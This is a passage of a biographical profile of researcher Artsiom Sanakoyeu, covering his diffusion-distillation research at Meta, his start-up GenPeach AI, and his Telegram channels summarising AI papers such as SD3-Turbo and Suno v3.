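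The older inputs help because they contain fewer errors. The starting noise contains none, and the teacher's process is deterministic, so in principle the noise already fixes the finished image. The older inputs are also a good source for the picture's rough layout. Kim and colleagues found that the network used them mostly in its lower layers, which handle coarse information, so they provided the inputs only to the lowest six of its 28 layers. This worked better than using them in every layer.

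In the main experiment, the networks generated 256 × 256 pixel images of ImageNet categories. The teacher, running for 25 steps, had an FID of 2.89. FID values from ImageNet and COCO are not comparable. A four-step student scored 10.25 with ordinary distillation. Autoregressive distillation improved this to 4.32 with about 1% more computation, and the student generated an image in 66 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100, compared with 494 for the teacher.

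Most of the improvement came from the starting noise. A student that received only this noise and the current image reached 4.45. When the teacher carried out the first three steps and the students only the last, the two kinds of student performed almost equally well, which supports accumulated errors as the explanation. With a discriminator added to the training, the new method reached 1.84, better than the teacher's 2.27 with 250 steps.

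The gain was much smaller for text prompts. Kim and colleagues distilled a 1.7-billion-parameter transformer version of Emu, which generates 1024 × 1024-pixel images, into a three-step student. The student's FID was 30.03, compared with 30.51 for ordinary step distillation from the same teacher and 27.97 for the teacher. It averaged 59.9% on CompBench, compared with 48.3% for Imagine Flash, but the two students had different teachers and resolutions, so the new distillation method probably accounts for only part of that difference.

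Research on reducing the computation used by diffusion models continued in 2026. *One Model, Many Budgets* (Haji-Ali, Menapace and colleagues, 2026) also lets a diffusion transformer vary its computation, partly because existing ones use as much on unimportant regions of an image as on important ones. Meta was still publishing in this area in August 2026, with *WaiT for the Signal*, a paper on flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion. By then the company had lost Peter Vajda, who managed its Emu research and co-wrote *Imagine Flash*. He was Meta's Director of Media Generation until 2026, according to Perfectbit, a data company he co-founded.

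### GenPeach AI

Sanakoyeu also appears to have left Meta, to run GenPeach AI, a start-up in Zürich. GetLatka's *How GenPeach AI CEO Artsiom Sanakoyeu grew GenPeach AI to $220K revenue*, an entry in a database of software companies, lists him as founder and chief executive. Built In's *GenPeach AI* describes the company as a research lab, founded in 2025, that develops models for generating images and video, with an emphasis on realistic people. Product Management Festival's *Anastasia Evsyukova*, a biography of the company's chief product officer, attributes its founding and backing to "research leaders from Meta, Google & DeepMind", but doesn't name them.

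The business figures are less certain. GetLatka, which uses company-supplied numbers or its own estimates, puts revenue at $220,000 and staff at two people in October 2025, while Built In lists ten employees and offices in Switzerland and Poland. The company may have grown between the two counts. GetLatka also reports no outside investment, which is hard to reconcile with the "backing" in Evsyukova's biography unless that means the founders' own money or advice. GetLatka's $660,000 valuation of the company is exactly three times revenue, so it may come from a formula rather than a share sale.

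Sanakoyeu's latest known publication, the April 2025 paper with Kim, is also the last dated evidence of him at Meta. Papers can appear some time after the work is finished, so he may have left Meta before then. If GetLatka's October 2025 figures date from his time as chief executive, he probably changed jobs during 2025. He is not known to have said when or why.

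## The Telegram channels Gradient Dude and эйай ньюз

A Telegram channel works like a one-way mailing list inside a messaging app. The owner posts, subscribers see the posts among their chats, and readers can comment only if the owner allows it. Anyone can read a public channel in a web browser. Channel owners forward one another's posts, which helps small channels gain readers.

### From one channel to two

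Sanakoyeu was already writing on Telegram as a doctoral student. In one early post he announced "some rebranding" and a new Instagram account, gradientdude, for less technical summaries of research. The rebranding probably happened around the summer of 2020, because soon afterwards he linked to a blog entry of his dated 1 August 2020. The channel must be somewhat older, possibly under another name, since he had posted before the rebranding, including about his chimpanzee paper. The earliest known posts are in English.

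Sanakoyeu describes Gradient Dude as a channel where a published researcher briefly summarizes AI papers, and adds, "Most ML feeds go for fluff, we go for the real meat." Many of the early summaries have separate parts for the problem, the method and the limitations. His post on Jukebox, a music generator that OpenAI released in 2020, starts with why music is hard to generate. A four-minute song at CD quality has more than ten million time steps, while GPT-2 could handle about 1,000 when working with text. He then explains that Jukebox compresses the sound, predicts the compressed version piece by piece and expands the result. He notes among its limitations that it cannot repeat a chorus and takes about nine hours to produce one minute of audio.

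Other posts teach basic techniques. One compares two ways of filling in missing parts of an image. A convolution is a small filter that slides over an image and combines neighbouring pixels, but near a hole some of those pixels are missing. Partial convolution ignores the missing pixels and marks the spot as valid if the filter covers even one valid pixel. Sanakoyeu points out that a 3 × 3 filter therefore treats a spot with one valid pixel the same as a spot with nine. Gated convolution instead learns how much of the filter's output to keep at each spot. It can also use guidance such as a sketch of what belongs in the hole.

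In early 2021 he began making YouTube videos too. The first was about the Lyft contest, in which his team had won $6,000.

He posted irregularly on Telegram. After one break he wrote "I'm back people!" and promised one or two posts a week. He probably returned around the summer of 2022, because the first papers he covered afterward were from conferences held then. One post a week from then until March 2024 would have come to more than 80 posts, but he seems to have covered only eight subjects in English, three of which were his own papers or his promotion.

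He was probably writing in Russian instead. After announcing his promotion, he told readers of the English channel that he was "getting back to juicy posts in english". In his next post, he referred them to эйай ньюз (@ai_newz) for an explanation of ADD, an earlier method for speeding up diffusion models. ADD came out in November 2023, and he does not seem to have covered it in English. This suggests that by the winter of 2023–24 he was writing mainly for the Russian channel and only occasionally for the English one.

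It is unclear when or why he started эйай ньюз. He mentions it to English readers only as a place to find more, and does not describe its audience or say whether it has co-authors or carries advertising.

His return to English appears to have been brief. Gradient Dude had 180 photos, 50 videos and 169 links when his guide to the music generator Suno was the newest post, and the totals were the same in February 2025, when the channel had about 2,630 subscribers. Nearly all his posts include a picture or a link, so he had probably posted little or nothing in between.

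### A technical post: SD3-Turbo

SD3-Turbo is a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3 that generates an image in four steps. Sanakoyeu begins his summary by calling its developers his "ex-colleagues", a reference to the Heidelberg group where Stable Diffusion originated.

The developers call their method Latent Adversarial Diffusion Distillation, or LADD. Like ADD, it combines distillation with a discriminator. Sanakoyeu explains LADD mainly by how it differs from ADD.

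ADD's discriminator is based on DINOv2, which works on pixels, so the student's compressed output has to pass through the decoder first. LADD's discriminator works directly on the compressed representation, which saves time and memory.

This discriminator is a copy of the teacher with a small classifier added after each attention block, a part of the network that combines information from different areas of the image. Each classifier predicts whether the image is real or generated. The student therefore gets feedback based on features from every stage of the discriminator, not just the last, and Sanakoyeu writes that this strengthens the training signal.

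LADD also drops the loss that measured how far the student's image was from the teacher's. Sanakoyeu writes that "it's said" the discriminator is enough if the developers choose the right mix of noise levels for training. They used very noisy inputs more often to help the student learn the overall structure of objects. The training images were generated by the teacher instead of being photographs, and they had various proportions, whereas ADD had used only squares. An add-on trained on people's preferences between images improved the results further.

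The post's summary is useful mainly to people who already work with such models, because Sanakoyeu does not define LoRA (the technique behind the add-on) or explain what an attention block does.

He is more cautious about the results. The student's images were about as good as the teacher's but followed the prompts less closely, which he had expected. He notes that the human evaluation was "conducted only on 128 prompts".

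That is a reasonable concern. If two models are equally good and the judges pick one winner per prompt, chance alone would often give one model anywhere from 41% to 59% of the wins over 128 prompts. The test could therefore miss a student that is slightly worse than its teacher. With 1,000 prompts, as in the human evaluation of Imagine Flash, the range would shrink to between 47% and 53%.

The developers also reported that SD3-Turbo beat Midjourney 6, a leading commercial image generator, on image quality and on how well images matched their prompts. Sanakoyeu found this "surprising" and looked forward to the release of the model's weights for "a reality check". With the weights, he could run the model on prompts its developers had not selected.

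### A practical post: Suno v3

The Suno guide came soon afterwards and requires no technical background. Suno v3 turns a written description and lyrics into a song with vocals. Sanakoyeu calls it the "absolute best" model of its kind but offers no measurements or side-by-side comparisons. He compares its arrival to that of the first text-to-image models, when people typed in random ideas at first and only later wanted to control the result.

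His guide is meant to give them that control. He recommends the custom mode, which has separate boxes for the description and the lyrics, and works like this:

1. Enter the description and all the lyrics. The first pass produces up to two minutes of music, usually an introduction, a verse and a chorus.
2. Press "continue", delete the lyrics that Suno has already sung and generate about another minute.
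3. Repeat this until no lyrics are left, then have Suno join the parts.

He writes that the description works best if it gives the genre first, then the mood or tempo, then particular instruments. Tags in square brackets among the lyrics can mark a verse, request a guitar solo or set a singing style. Without an end tag, the song may not finish. A tag for instrumental passages keeps Suno from inventing words, and accents on vowels can change the pronunciation.

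Sanakoyeu's advice comes from trial and error, and he doesn't explain how Suno works internally. He warns that the tags may fail and that the songs often don't follow the user's ideas. His 2020 post on Jukebox had explained why a computer could hardly produce a song at all. By 2024, music generation had advanced enough that his guide told readers how to get a song onto streaming services.

### Opinions on AI

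Sanakoyeu writes much more about how models work than about their effects on society. He has called himself a "Deep Learning evangelist", and his posts are often enthusiastic. His opinions on the AI industry mostly appear in comments on particular companies.

When OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2021, Sanakoyeu joked that the organisation, founded as a non-profit, was "more and more about profit". He also found the decision understandable, because robotics research is expensive and so is the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, which he described as AI able to learn every task a person can do and more. He added that he was a bit sad that robots were still lagging behind.

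He was harsher about Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg start-up that had just raised $27 million and hoped to rival OpenAI. In *German startup aims to become "Europe's OpenAI"*, probably written in the second half of 2021, he complained that nobody on its machine learning team had a major scientific achievement. He answered its promise to be more open than OpenAI with "lol", and suspected that it might end up as a consulting business dependent on government money. He argued that Europe was so eager to keep up with the United States and China that it handed out funding "at the first opportunity".

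He based much of this on the team's academic record, which is a narrow way to judge a company. A start-up can also succeed through engineering or by knowing its customers, and reproducing published models takes considerable engineering skill, though he treated it as a lesser achievement. He admitted that he was "not a startup expert" and asked readers what they thought.

Connor Leahy, a member of Aleph Alpha's team, had co-founded EleutherAI, a non-profit created to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3 language model and release it openly. In the same post, Sanakoyeu wrote that EleutherAI was "simply reproducing results of OpenAI". He did not discuss the value of an open version. Still, he likes it when developers release their work. He often notes whether a paper's code is available, and he wanted the SD3-Turbo weights so that he could test the developers' claims.

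He rarely discusses risk. In 2022 he covered a deepfake method that replaces a person's whole head in a video instead of only the face. He praised how well it preserved hair and eyebrows and criticised the twitchy edges, but did not mention possible misuse. He is not known to have taken a position in English on AI regulation or catastrophic risks from AI.

### Writing about his own field

Sanakoyeu's research helps him see weaknesses that a general reader would miss, and he knows some of the people he writes about. Before summarising a paper on animating faces, he talked to its first author. He still criticised the blurred results and suggested that a discriminator might sharpen them.

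He also criticised his colleagues' work. One post covers a style transfer method from Heidelberg that adjusts brush strokes instead of pixels. He told readers that his colleagues had developed it and called the results "excellent", but warned that a one-megapixel image took 10 to 20 minutes. His own 2018 system took a fraction of a second for a somewhat smaller image.

Sanakoyeu is usually open about such connections. On his homepage he describes his employer only as "one of the FAANG companies", a group of large technology firms that includes Meta, but on Telegram he named Facebook Reality Labs as soon as he joined, and said he hoped he would still have enough freedom to choose his research. In his gradientdude posts about *VisCo Grids* and *Avatars Grow Legs*, he makes clear that the papers are his own. When he recommended in3D, an app that makes 3D avatars, he mentioned that friends had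 created it. However, when he announced a YouTube video on CliqueCNN, he did not mention that he had helped develop the method.

In spring 2021, around the time of his post *GANsformer or StyleGAN2 on steroids*, he also shared a job advertisement from Facebook AI, telling software engineers the "good news" that it was starting a two-year programme for people without an academic background in AI. He joined the company that June. It is unclear whether he already had an offer when he shared the advertisement.

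His summaries show little sign that he favoured his employer. Soon after joining Facebook, he praised a Google diffusion model that enlarged tiny pictures, calling its results "shocking", meaning impressive. He was similarly excited when Nvidia released the code for its image generator StyleGAN3.

The SD3-Turbo post raises a more serious conflict of interest. About a month later, Meta published Imagine Flash, a competing method Sanakoyeu had helped develop, so he was almost certainly working on it when he wrote the summary. His readers knew he worked at Meta GenAI, and he had just told them about an unnamed generative AI project there, but he did not tell them he was working on the same problem as the SD3-Turbo team. He may not have been free to do so, since Meta had not yet published the paper.

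His summary was mostly favourable to the rival method, and its doubts were reasonable, so the conflict of interest does not seem to have distorted it. But it left out a useful comparison with Imagine Flash. The SD3-Turbo developers had dropped the loss that compares the student with the teacher, while the Imagine Flash team kept a version of it and got much worse images without it. The two teams used different models and discriminators, so their results don't contradict each other, but they do suggest that a discriminator alone may not be enough for every model. Sanakoyeu was unusually well placed to add that caveat.
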